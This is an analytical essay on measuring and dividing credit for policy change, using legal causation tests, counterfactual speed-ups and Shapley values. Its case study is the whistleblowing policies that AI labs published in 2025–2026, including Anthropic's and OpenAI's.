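Lawyers worked on redundancy long before charity evaluators did. Their usual test for whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened but for the act, which is a yes-or-no version of counterfactual impact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test in criminal law and the law of civil wrongs in the English-speaking world.

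In the standard counterexample, two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so neither passes the but-for test, and neither seems to have caused the damage. Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined. The law uniformly refuses to conclude that neither fire was a cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though the philosopher David Lewis was less sure what to think about such cases.

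The UK Supreme Court faced a much larger version of this problem during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many businesses had insurance against losses caused by an infectious disease within 25 miles of their premises, and they claimed on it when government restrictions interrupted their trade in March 2020. The insurers replied that the government would have imposed the same national restrictions even without any cases within 25 miles of the business making the claim.

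In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021), Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt agreed that the government would probably have imposed the same restrictions without the Covid-19 cases within 25 miles of any one policyholder. But they rejected the insurers' conclusion that those cases therefore hadn't caused the restrictions. The government had responded to all the cases in the country, so the judges treated each one as an equal cause. About 20 circles with a 25-mile radius would cover England, and applying the insurers' reasoning to each circle in turn would imply that no cases anywhere in England had caused the restrictions.

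The judges borrowed two examples from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. In one, 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. In the other, a company's directors vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. No single push or vote was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to say that nobody's push destroyed the bus. The second example could easily describe a lab's board voting on a safety policy.

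Hamblen and Leggatt still thought that the but-for test gives the right answer in the vast majority of cases. In their view, its more obvious weakness is that it counts too many things as causes. A ship's cargo would not have been lost at sea but for the decision to build the ship, or the buyer's decision to order the cargo. Similarly, the lab's founders and first investors were also necessary for the policy in version 1, so each of them had an impact of 100 points too. The sum of 300 covers only the three parties someone chose to list, and a longer list would raise it to 500 or 1,000 without making the policy any better.

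Some lawyers have tried to save the test by describing the result in more detail. They argue that both fires were necessary for the house to burn down exactly as it did. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this trick can make anything a cause. For example, if the description of an injury mentions that the victim was wearing a hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury as described.

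Organizations can do the same when they say that a lab would not have adopted "this policy" without them. If "this policy" means the exact text, the claim is true even of an organization that only got a comma changed. Counterfactual impact handles this better than the but-for test because it measures value. If the policy is worth 100 points and would have been worth 95 without C's suggestions, C's impact is 5. If the suggestions made the policy no better, C's impact is 0, even though the text would have been different without them.

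### The NESS test

The best-known alternative to the but-for test is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something caused a result if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré set out the underlying idea in 1959. Ingeborg Puppe and Richard Wright developed it independently of each other in the 1980s, and Wright named the test.

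In version 2, R's draft and C's campaign form a sufficient set. The draft alone isn't enough, so C's campaign was a cause. S's argument also forms a sufficient set with the draft, so it was a cause for the same reason. R's draft was a cause because it is necessary to both sets. In version 1, the only sufficient set contains all three parties, and each is necessary to it. Under the NESS test, then, R, C and S all caused the policy in both versions.

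Not every organization counts as a cause under this test. Adding the charity X to the set of R and C gives a set that is still sufficient, but it would be sufficient without X too, so X was not a cause.

The test also handles cases with many contributors. Wright and Puppe use the example of three people who vote for a proposal that needs only two votes. Each vote is necessary to a pair that would have carried the proposal, so each is a cause. In Halstead's case, any group plus 49 others is sufficient, but the 49 alone are not, so all 100 groups caused the policy even though none had any counterfactual impact.

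A party that comes too late, however, doesn't cause the outcome. If one fire destroys a house before a second arrives, the second didn't cause the damage. Suppose that in version 2, S had won over the lab's leadership in March, and C had planned to start campaigning in April. S caused the policy and C did not, but S's counterfactual impact is only the value of having the policy a little earlier, since C would soon have succeeded anyway. Looking only at impact would barely distinguish S, who changed the leaders' minds, from C, which never got the chance.

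This matters for harms too. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it. The first release does all the damage. None of the ten has any counterfactual impact, because the other nine would have released the model anyway. Sempere would divide the damage equally among them. Under the NESS test, only the first person to release the model caused the damage.

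Some legal scholars dispute the NESS test's results. Wright and Puppe describe the legal theorist Friedrich Toepel as almost alone in insisting that when two causes are each sufficient, neither individually caused the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Mark Kelman saw the test as a failed repair of the counterfactual approach and concluded that causation in law isn't a matter of fact at all.

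The bigger problem for a funder is that the NESS test doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. Wright holds that someone who adds a teaspoon of water to a flood has contributed to it, though only minimally, and generally shouldn't be liable for the damage. On that view, a person who signed one petition could be a cause of a lab's policy just as R was. Hamblen and Leggatt were less willing to treat this as purely a question of fact. They thought whether one of very many contributions should be called a cause depends on why somebody is asking.

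The NESS test gives a more exact meaning to the claim that an organization contributed to a change, and shows that the claim can be true even when the organization made no difference. Wright and Puppe draw this distinction in law. A defendant may have caused an injury and still not be responsible for it if the victim would almost certainly have suffered it anyway from something for which nobody was responsible. An evaluator of version 2 could likewise report both that C helped cause the policy and that the lab would have adopted it without C.

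### Which absence?

A claim of counterfactual impact also needs to specify what is missing from the imagined world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a sailor who drowns after someone has negligently destroyed the ship's life preserver. To judge whether the destruction mattered, we have to imagine that it didn't happen, but that leaves open what happened instead. Heavy seas might have destroyed the life preserver anyway. Wright and Puppe raise the same difficulty about a driver who was going ten miles an hour over the speed limit. If he hadn't been speeding, he might have been driving more slowly or playing golf.

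Courts usually remove only the act in question and change as little else as they can. In lab policy, one might remove at least three things, and they give different answers. In version 1, the lab would have adopted nothing without C's campaign, so the campaign's impact is 100 points. But if nobody had founded C, its staff might have run the same campaign from another organization. If there was an even chance of that, C's existence had an expected impact of 50 points. And if one donor gave C $100,000 that another donor would otherwise have given, that grant had no impact on the policy, although it left the other donor with $100,000 to spend elsewhere.

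So "the policy would not exist without us" could mean three different things. A donor deciding whether to renew a grant needs to know what would happen without the grant, and annual reports are least likely to discuss that.

### What a sum of impacts would measure

Counterfactual impact works well for someone who controls one party's choice. If C's staff knew in advance that they were in version 1, they would know that 100 points depended on their campaign. R and S could say the same about their own work, but the world would still lose all 100 points if C didn't campaign.

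Adding these figures up is a mistake because each one is the difference in value between the actual world and another possible world. In version 1, the actual world is worth 100 points, so 300 could be such a difference only if another world were worth −200 points. Removing any combination of the three parties doesn't produce that world. If all three were absent, the lab would adopt nothing and the score would be 0.

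A group's impact has to be calculated separately, by subtracting the outcome if none of its members had acted from the actual outcome. A funder who paid for both R and C in version 1 changed the outcome by 100 points, not 200. In version 2, someone who talked both C and S out of acting would have lowered the outcome by 100 points, even though their separate impacts add up to zero.

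## Changes that would have come later anyway

In the three-party example, a lab that doesn't adopt the policy now never adopts it. Real labs usually have more than one chance. If a campaign fails in the spring, the same company may publish a similar policy in the autumn because a competitor has done so or a law is about to take effect, or it may publish a weaker one. Often, a lab would probably have adopted the policy later without the campaign. Depending on how much later, the campaign's impact can be close to zero or close to the full value of the policy.

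### What a year is worth

Suppose the policy's 100 points build up at 20 a year over five years, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030, when a law takes its place. Without C's campaign, the lab would have adopted the same policy at the start of 2027. The world would have had four years of it, worth 80 points, so C's impact is 100 − 80 = 20 points. As a formula:

Impact of a speed-up = value per year × years gained

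C's contribution depends heavily on the fixed end date. If the policy instead did its good in the first five years after adoption, a year's delay would postpone the 100 points without reducing them, and C would have achieved very little. A fixed end date seems more realistic for lab policies, because a safeguard adopted in 2027 does nothing about a model released in 2026.

Some years may also be worth more than others. If the danger grows as models improve, the five years might be worth 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40 points, and adopting the policy a year earlier would gain only the first 5.

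C may have made the policy stronger as well as earlier. Suppose that without C, the lab would have adopted a weaker version worth 14 points a year. If it had adopted that version on the same day, C's impact would be 100 − 70 = 30 points. If it had adopted it a year later, the four remaining years would have been worth 56 points, and C's impact would be 100 − 56 = 44 points.

An evaluator who doesn't know what the lab would have done can put a probability on each possibility:

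| What the lab would have done without C | Chance | Points lost | Chance × points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the policy on the same day | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Adopted it one year later | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| Adopted it two years later | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| Not adopted it within the five years | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Expected impact of C | | | 36 |

On these numbers, there is an 80 percent chance that the policy would have come anyway, but C's expected impact is still more than a third of the policy's value. More than half of that impact comes from the 20 percent chance that the lab would have done nothing. If the evaluator moves ten percentage points from that possibility to "one year later", the expected impact falls from 36 to 28.

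A donor's decision can depend on this. C cost $1 million, and the unrelated charity X yields 40 points for the same money. Taking the work of R and S as given, C looks far better than X if the policy depended entirely on C, but slightly worse if C's work was worth 36 points. If C only sped up the policy, it had to bring it forward by two years to match X.

### Asking for a date

Halstead wrote in 2018 that when he and his colleagues at Founders Pledge looked at groups working on policy change, they first asked how much credit each group should take for a particular change. The groups gave answers such as "40%", but he didn't really understand what that meant. They found it worked better to ask when the campaign and the policy change would have happened if the group hadn't acted, though he called this "obviously a very difficult question".

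The percentages were no use because they could mean different things. A group that claims 40 percent might mean that it did 40 percent of the work, from which a donor can learn almost nothing about its impact. It might also mean that the lab would have had a 40 percent chance of doing nothing without it, or that it brought the change forward by two years out of five. The last two readings are each worth 40 points in the example, but an evaluator would check them in completely different ways.

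Halstead's question applies to the campaign as well as the policy, because another group might have run the same campaign. If that group would have started six months after C and worked just as fast, C brought the policy change forward by six months, even if the lab would have taken years to change without any campaign.

Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours at the time, wrote in 2018 that when the organization estimated its own impact, it usually assumed its advice had led people to change careers 0.5 to 4 years earlier than they otherwise would have. It rarely claimed more than 30 percent of the impact of a career change, by which Todd meant counterfactual impact, not a share of credit. It also sometimes counted other groups' costs.

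In the example, a speed-up of 0.5 to 4 years is worth 10 to 80 points. That range is less of a problem for a careers organization, which can ask many people what they had been planning and hope the errors roughly cancel out. A lab adopts a policy once, and the people who know what it was planning often can't say. Both accounts describe the organizations' methods in 2018, which may have changed since.

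### Anthropic publishes its reporting policy

The policy Anthropic published in December 2025 sets out how employees can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to AIWI, reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer, and employees can file them anonymously through an outside service.

The policy existed before it was published. By 2024 Anthropic's staff could already report such breaches anonymously, so only the publication needs explaining. Anyone who sped it up gained only some extra months in which employees and outsiders could read and criticize the rules.

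Publication was also only partial. Before it published the full text, Anthropic had pointed to its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices that summarizes three channels for raising concerns. In answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy covered five kinds of concern, including violations of the law and misleading statements about AI capabilities. The December document covers breaches of the RSP, but the company's policies on other misconduct were still private.

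Several people and groups had asked for more openness. In 2024, individuals asked in online discussions to see the details of the reporting policy. One of them said the only harm they could think of from sharing the details was revealing that the policy was weak. An Anthropic employee replied that it mattered much more whether the company really followed the policy, and that publishing internal documents took up staff time and invited misreadings. The questioner mostly accepted this. More than a year passed before Anthropic published anything, so the requests clearly weren't enough on their own.

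In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) rated Anthropic's policy "Fragments Public" and gave OpenAI the top rating for publishing its policy in full. AIWI (2025) launched its campaign the same month with a press release that named Anthropic among the companies that had not published their policies. Transformer reported that AIWI also lobbied companies privately.

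Anthropic also had its own reasons. It had proposed a federal law that would bar a lab from punishing employees who raise concerns about breaches of its safety framework. But The Information reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets.

The best public evidence about timing is a sentence in Anthropic's answers to the Future of Life Institute, published in November 2025: "We expect to share more publicly in the near future." Anthropic already intended to publish something by then, so nothing that happened later can have given it the idea. But by November the campaign had been running for four months and California's SB 53 was already law, so Anthropic was about equally likely to write that sentence whether the campaign or the law had influenced it.

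Comparing Anthropic with other companies helps a little more. In late January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI's campaign targeted all three, so it can't have been enough by itself to make a company publish. It may still have made a difference at Anthropic if the company was already inclined to publish and needed a reason to do it soon.

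### What the law required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but not their whistleblowing policies. They must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and must notify these employees of their rights. They must also send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports and their responses to officers and directors every quarter.

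The law took effect on January 1, 2026. If it had required publication, Anthropic would have had to publish by then, so whoever persuaded it to publish in December would have made that happen a few weeks sooner at most. But the law didn't require publication. Anthropic could legally have kept the document private for years, so persuading it could have brought publication forward by that long.

European rules come closer to requiring publication. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act, mentions making the whistleblower policy "readily available to workers such as by publishing it on their website". Publishing is only an example, and a company could presumably comply by posting the policy on its internal network. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026),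 a guide for lab staff, lists Anthropic among the code's signatories. Signatories have had to follow the code since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026.

### Did Anthropic act without regulatory pressure?

AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, had been more cautious shortly before, telling Transformer he was glad that Anthropic seemed to be acting without any *direct* pressure from regulators.

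Koch's account is well supported. Neither SB 53 nor the European code required Anthropic to publish, and there is no public sign that a regulator asked it to. Anthropic also had not faced a dispute like the one over non-disclosure agreements that preceded OpenAI's publication in 2024.

AIWI's own wording is harder to defend. SB 53 was about to impose duties on how companies handle internal reports, and the European code listed publication as one way to meet a standard that Anthropic had accepted. On December 19, Anthropic published the framework that SB 53 requires. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's lawyers were probably reviewing its reporting rules that autumn anyway. If so, much of the staff time that the employee cited in 2024 as a reason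 not to publish was already being spent on complying with the law.

Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53, so it evidently expected to have to comply, although the law may not have applied to it. The heavier duties fall on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that in January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions.

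It's also hard to treat SB 53 as outside pressure, because Anthropic had endorsed the bill. An analysis for the California Assembly lists Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors and Anthropic as a supporter. If the law prompted the publication, each of the three sponsors could claim some of the impact, and so could Anthropic for supporting the bill.

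AIWI doesn't claim that its campaign sped up the publication, but its statement may give that impression, because a reader who rules out regulators and scandals is left mainly with campaigners and the company's own wishes as explanations. The generous wording isn't much evidence either way, because AIWI had promised on its campaign page to commend companies that became more transparent and would have praised Anthropic whatever the reason.

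### Guessing the missing date

To estimate AIWI's impact, someone has to guess when Anthropic would have published if there had been no campaign. The following probabilities are invented. Say there was a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would have published in December 2025 anyway, a 25 percent chance that it would have done so eight months later, when European enforcement began, and a 15 percent chance that it would have taken another two years. The campaign's expected speed-up is then:

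0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.15 × 24 = 5.6 months

Someone who thinks Anthropic was going to publish anyway might put the chances at 85, 10 and 5 percent, which gives an estimate of 2 months. Someone who gives more weight to how long the company had kept the policy private might put them at 30, 40 and 30 percent, which gives 10.4 months. The highest estimate is about five times the lowest, and the public record doesn't rule out either.

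Anthropic could narrow this down with internal documents. A draft prepared for publication before July 2025 would mean that the campaign at most saved time in finishing the work. An internal message from August proposing publication because of the campaign would be nearly conclusive evidence that the campaign contributed, but it wouldn't show when someone would have proposed publication otherwise.

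### OpenAI's revision in January 2026

On January 12, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a new version of its policy on raising concerns. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership. AIWI reports that the policy grew from 3 pages to 13 and that it now significantly or partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. For example, OpenAI now promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and treats AI safety concerns as a separate category.

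OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI's findings arrived, which AIWI states prominently in its own account, so the eight improvements may not all be due to AIWI. The right comparison is between the published policy and the draft OpenAI had at that point, which outsiders haven't seen. If the draft already contained five of the eight improvements, AIWI's feedback can have added three at most. It might also have added none, or have stopped OpenAI from later dropping some of the five.

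Another explanation is that OpenAI changed the policy to comply with SB 53, which had taken effect eleven days earlier. The new policy refers to the law and links to the California attorney general's page for whistleblowers. But AIWI found that the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors that the law requires. OpenAI may do both without saying so in the policy, but if it had rewritten the text only to comply with SB 53, it would probably have included them.

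Anthropic's example may also have influenced OpenAI. The Information wrote that OpenAI's update followed similar steps from Anthropic and could put pressure on other companies. OpenAI's text has separate provisions for the EU and several countries, which probably took longer to write than the few weeks between the two publications. Anthropic is therefore more likely to have affected the date of the update than its content.

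Anthropic has since revised its policy too, releasing the new version to staff in February 2026 and to the public on March 24, according to its log of changes to the RSP. The new version adds reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The public waited about a month for this version, compared with more than a year for the original.

### When several groups gained the same months

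Estimating when the lab would otherwise have adopted the policy, rather than whether it would have, makes claims of impact more realistic, but the claims can still add up to more than the combined impact. In the example with 20 points a year, suppose the lab adopted the policy in 2026 but would have waited until 2027 if any or all of R, C and S had been missing. Each of them then brought the policy forward by a year, an impact of 20 points. Their claims add up to 60 points, but their combined impact is only 20 because all three claims are for the same year.

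Speed-ups add up correctly when each group saves different months. Suppose R's draft is ready and the lab would have adopted the policy in January 2027 with neither C nor S, in July 2026 with either one of them, and in January 2026 with both. C and S each saved six months, worth 10 points, and together they saved the full year, worth 20. If either one had been enough for the January 2026 date, their work would have been redundant, and removing only one of them would not have delayed the policy.

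AIWI, the Future of Life Institute and SB 53's sponsors could each sincerely tell a donor that Anthropic published six months earlier because of them. Their claims might add up to eighteen months, or they might all refer to the same six. To find out, the donor would also have to ask when Anthropic would have published if none of them had acted, and no single group is well placed to answer that.

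## Dividing credit into shares that add up to 100 percent

When three groups claim credit for the same six months, one remedy is to agree on the total first and then divide it. Each group gets a credit share, or portion of the result, and the shares add up to 100 percent. That stops anyone from counting one policy three times. But somebody has to choose a rule for dividing the credit, and different rules give very different answers even when everyone agrees about what happened.

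### Equal shares and shares by spending

The simplest rule gives every party the same share. R, C and S get 33.3 points each in both versions of the three-party example. An evaluator needs only a list of names, so the shares depend heavily on who is on it. Suppose the charity X signs an open letter that makes no difference to the lab, and the evaluator adds X to the list. Each of the four parties now gets 25 points, and X has as much credit for a signature as R has for writing the policy.

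Dividing credit by spending gives R 66.7 points and C 33.3, because donors paid $2 million for R's work and $1 million for C's. S gets 0 because the lab paid its salaries, even though in version 1 the lab would have adopted no policy without S. Wasteful spending also raises an organization's share. If R had spent $4 million on the same draft, it would have gotten 80 points. Donors can't use these shares to compare R with C, because the rule makes them equally cost-effective by definition. The policy yielded 100 points for $3 million, so each gets 33.3 points per $1 million, whatever it did with the money.

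Both rules work well when the parties are interchangeable. In Sempere's example, Alice and Bob each put $1,000 into a single project worth 15 units of good, and both rules give them 7.5 units each. But R, C and S are not interchangeable. What each could have achieved without the others differs between the two versions, and equal and spending-based shares don't reflect that difference.

### The Shapley value

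In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that takes it into account. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". A coalition here is any group of the parties, from one to all of them, whether or not its members formed a real alliance.

A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group's value when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. Three parties can join in six orders.

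In version 1 the group achieves nothing until it is complete, so whoever joins last adds all 100 points. Each party comes last in two of the six orders and gets 33.3 points. Version 2 takes a little more work:

| Order of joining | R adds | C adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, C, S | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| R, S, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, R, S | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, S, R | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| S, R, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
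| S, C, R | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

C adds something only if it joins after R and before S. In every other order, when C joins, either R hasn't yet supplied the draft or S has already supplied the pressure.

Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the general formula. In slightly different notation, it is:

Shapley value of party i = the sum, over every group G that includes i, of [(g − 1)! × (n − g)! / n!] × [v(G) − v(G without i)]

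Here n is the number of parties, g is the number in the group G, and v(G) is the value that G would produce by itself. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which i arrives after the rest of G and before everyone else. With three parties, it equals 1/3 for groups of one, 1/6 for groups of two and 1/3 for the group of all three. In version 2, C adds value only to the pair of R and C, so C gets 1/6 × 100 = 16.7 points.

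When the group includes every party, the second bracket is the party's counterfactual impact. With three parties, counterfactual impact gets a third of the weight in the average, and the rest goes to what the party would have added to smaller groups that never acted alone.

| | Equal share | Spending share | Shapley value, version 1 | Shapley value, version 2 | Counterfactual impact, version 1 | Counterfactual impact, version 2 |
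|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 100 | 0 |
| S | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Sum | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

R's counterfactual impact is the same in both versions, but its Shapley value is twice as high in version 2, because there C and S can replace each other but nobody can replace R. Sempere gets the same numbers for a job with two qualified applicants: 66.7 for the organization and 16.7 for each applicant. With n applicants, the organization's share is n/(n + 1) of the total, so with three it gets 75. (Sempere gives 85.7 for seven applicants, but that is the figure for six, and the correct figure is 87.5.) So if more campaign groups could each have supplied the necessary pressure, R's share would rise toward 100 even though R had done nothing more.

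### Credit for causes that were not necessary

The Shapley value gives some credit to redundant parties, who get none under counterfactual impact. Partly for this reason, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) recommends using it to divide damages among wrongdoers.

One of their cases has the same structure as version 2. Three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a pond where someone raises salmon, and the fish die because the total exceeds 75. The first firm's 50 units were necessary to kill the fish, but not enough without the chemical from one of the other two. Under the but-for test, a court would hold only the first firm liable. The Shapley value assigns that firm two thirds of the damage and each of the others a sixth.

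Ferey and Dehez also say that the Shapley value is consistent with the NESS test. In cases like these, where the result either happens or doesn't, the Shapley value gives a positive share to exactly the parties that the test identifies as causes, and it also determines the size of each share.

A share doesn't show whether the outcome depended on the contributor, as another of their cases illustrates. A bridge collapses under 16 units of weight, and a train weighs 10. One person has put 6 units on the bridge, and two others have put 3 units each. Once the train is on the bridge, either the first person's load or the other two together would be enough to collapse it. Working through the six orders gives the first person two thirds of the credit and the others a sixth each, the same as in the pond. But here the bridge would have collapsed even if any one of the three had added nothing, so nobody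 had any counterfactual impact. A donor deciding whether to renew R's grant therefore couldn't tell from a score of 66.7 points whether the policy depended on R or the lab would have adopted it without R.

### The conditions behind the formula

Shapley derived his formula by listing conditions that a fair division should meet and proving that only one rule meets them all. *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) lists the four conditions usually used today.

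The first condition, called efficiency, is that the shares add up to the total. Counterfactual impact does not meet this condition in version 1.

Symmetry requires equal shares for parties that add the same amount to every group. C and S do in version 2, so they must get the same share even though C cost donors $1 million and S cost them nothing.

Under the null-player condition, a party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing. X's signature on the open letter now earns it 0 points instead of 25. C is not a null player in version 2 because it adds 100 points when it joins R alone, even though it adds nothing to the group of R and S.

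The last condition, linearity, requires that shares from separate games add up. Suppose R, C and S work on policies at two labs, the first as in version 1 and the second as in version 2. R's share of the combined 200 points must be 33.3 + 66.7 = 100. An evaluator therefore gets the same answer from one report on both labs as from adding the results of two separate reports.

Sempere's 2019 essay, which introduced many charity evaluators to the idea, lists the same four conditions but misdescribes two of them. Linearity, as Sobolev states it, is about adding up separate games. Sempere explains it as "order indifference", meaning that it doesn't matter who goes first. The Shapley value has that property, but so do equal division and counterfactual impact, since none of them uses information about who acted first. His follow-up essay, *Shapley Values II* (2020), describes linearity correctly.

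He also wrote in 2019 that the null-player condition follows from the other three. Equal division shows that this is wrong, because it satisfies the other three and still gives X 25 points. The mistake is understandable, because Shapley's original paper had only three conditions, but its version of efficiency was stronger. As Sobolev states it, if a group contains everyone who makes any difference, the shares of that group alone must add up to the total. Anyone outside the group therefore gets nothing, so this version of efficiency already includes the null-player condition.

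This matters because the Shapley value is often defended on the grounds that it follows from a few principles nobody could reject. Three of the four principles are not enough to single it out. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues replace the null-player condition with a weaker one and find that any mixture of equal division and the Shapley value then qualifies. A half-and-half mixture would give R, C and S 50, 25 and 25 points in version 2, and would give X 12.5 if X were on the list. *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) shows that the choice of rule can depend on which kind of party must get nothing. The Shapley value is the only possible rule if that is a party that adds nothing, while equal division is the only possible rule if it is a party that ruins every group it joins.

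Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues object to the null-player condition on ethical grounds. Applied to national income, it would justify giving the unemployed nothing, and many people think need or membership also gives someone a claim to a share. The objection is much weaker when dividing credit for a lab's policy. X doesn't need any of the credit, and a donor who asks who brought the policy about has no reason to be told about X. The objection is stronger if the shares determine prize money, since a group may have worked hard on something that turned out to add nothing.

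The economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the formula also follows from efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, without linearity or the null-player condition. Strong monotonicity requires that a party's share never fall when what it adds to each group stays the same or increases. Someone who finds linearity too technical to count as a principle of fairness may find this derivation easier to accept.

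Linearity is useful in practice, however. An evaluator who doesn't know which version happened can calculate the shares for each and average them, as Sempere suggests doing for any uncertain quantity. If versions 1 and 2 are equally likely, R gets 50 points and C and S get 25 each, which still adds up to 100.

None of the conditions takes effort into account, which creates what Sempere calls a problem of parasites. Peter hears of a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and phones Anna, who supplies all of it. Pamela hears of a similar project and also phones Anna, but does half the work and pays half the cost herself. Both calls were necessary, so Peter and Pamela each get half the credit for their own project. Similarly, in version 1 of the lab example, S might get a third of the credit for one well-timed conversation.

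The Shapley value can be weighted. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that the weighted version matches a two-step procedure, proposed for American injury law, that divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. If R has a weight of 2 and C and S each have a weight of 1, version 1 gives R 50 points and C and S 25 each. But someone has to choose the weights, and R, C and S will probably disagree about them for the same reasons they disagreed about credit.

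### Who counts as a party

The calculations so far have taken the list of parties as given. But outsiders rarely see what a lab's staff do, so an evaluator might easily leave S out and treat its work as part of the background. In version 1, R and C then get 50 points each instead of 33.3. In version 2, R's draft is enough on its own once S's argument is part of the background, so R gets all 100 points and C's share falls from 16.7 to 0.

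Adding a party changes the shares too. The three-party example leaves out the lab's leadership, which adopts the policy whenever the conditions hold. If the leadership counts as a fourth, necessary party, everyone gets 25 points in version 1. In version 2, R and the leadership get 41.7 each, and C and S get 8.3 each. The founders and first investors were also necessary, and adding any of them would reduce everyone else's share further. A longer list changes the individual Shapley values because their total is fixed. It doesn't change any party's counterfactual impact, but it raises the sum of those impacts.

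The researcher Ozzie Gooen contributed a puzzle to Sempere's follow-up. Emma could save 30 drowning puppies alone, but she calls Phil and together they save 50. Strictly, Gooen says, each deserves only "an infinitesimal fraction" of the credit, because their parents were necessary, and so were their parents' parents. If only Emma and Phil are counted, Emma gets credit for 40 puppies and Phil for 10. Evaluators of lab policy also have to decide how far back to assign credit. An account of Responsible Scaling Policies that begins with METR's work in 2023 leaves out whoever made that work possible.

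Even if everyone agrees on who was involved, they may disagree on how many parties that makes. Sempere imagines an Indian state of 10 million people that spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 percent of them. An NGO spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the figure to 35 percent, or another 500,000 people. The reminders would have achieved nothing without the government's program, so the NGO gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations. He then splits the government into ten bodies with equal budgets, all of them necessary:

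| | Government as one party | Government as ten parties |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinations credited to the NGO | 250,000 | about 45,500 |
| NGO's cost per vaccination | $0.40 | $2.20 |
| Vaccinations credited to the government, in all | 3.25 million | about 3.45 million |
| Government's cost per vaccination | $18.46 | about $17.40 |

The NGO looks more than five times as expensive in the second column, although nobody has done anything differently. It's still much cheaper than the government, so the ranking doesn't change in this case. The NGO's counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations at $0.20 each in both columns, because removing the NGO has the same effect however one counts the government.

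An organization's share can depend on whether it is listed as one group or several. Sempere writes that the Shapley value gives agents an incentive to split up as much as possible. In one of his puzzles, one group pulls puppies out of a pond and a second dries them, and each gets credit for 15 of the 30 puppies they save. The second group then spins off a third to look after the towels. Each of the three now gets credit for 10, so the two that used to be one have 20 between them.

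Splitting doesn't always increase an organization's share of the credit, though. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, showed that two parties gain by merging if the presence of others makes them less complementary, and lose if it makes them more complementary. Two parties are complementary when they add more together than the sum of what each would add alone.

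Suppose C and S merge in the three-party example. In version 1, they are complements given R's draft, because neither adds anything without the other but together they add 100. Merging lowers their joint share from 66.7 to 50. In version 2, they are substitutes given the draft, because either one adds 100 and the other then adds nothing. Merging raises their joint share from 33.3 to 50. So C's staff would need to know which version they were in to decide whether to describe themselves as part of a coalition.

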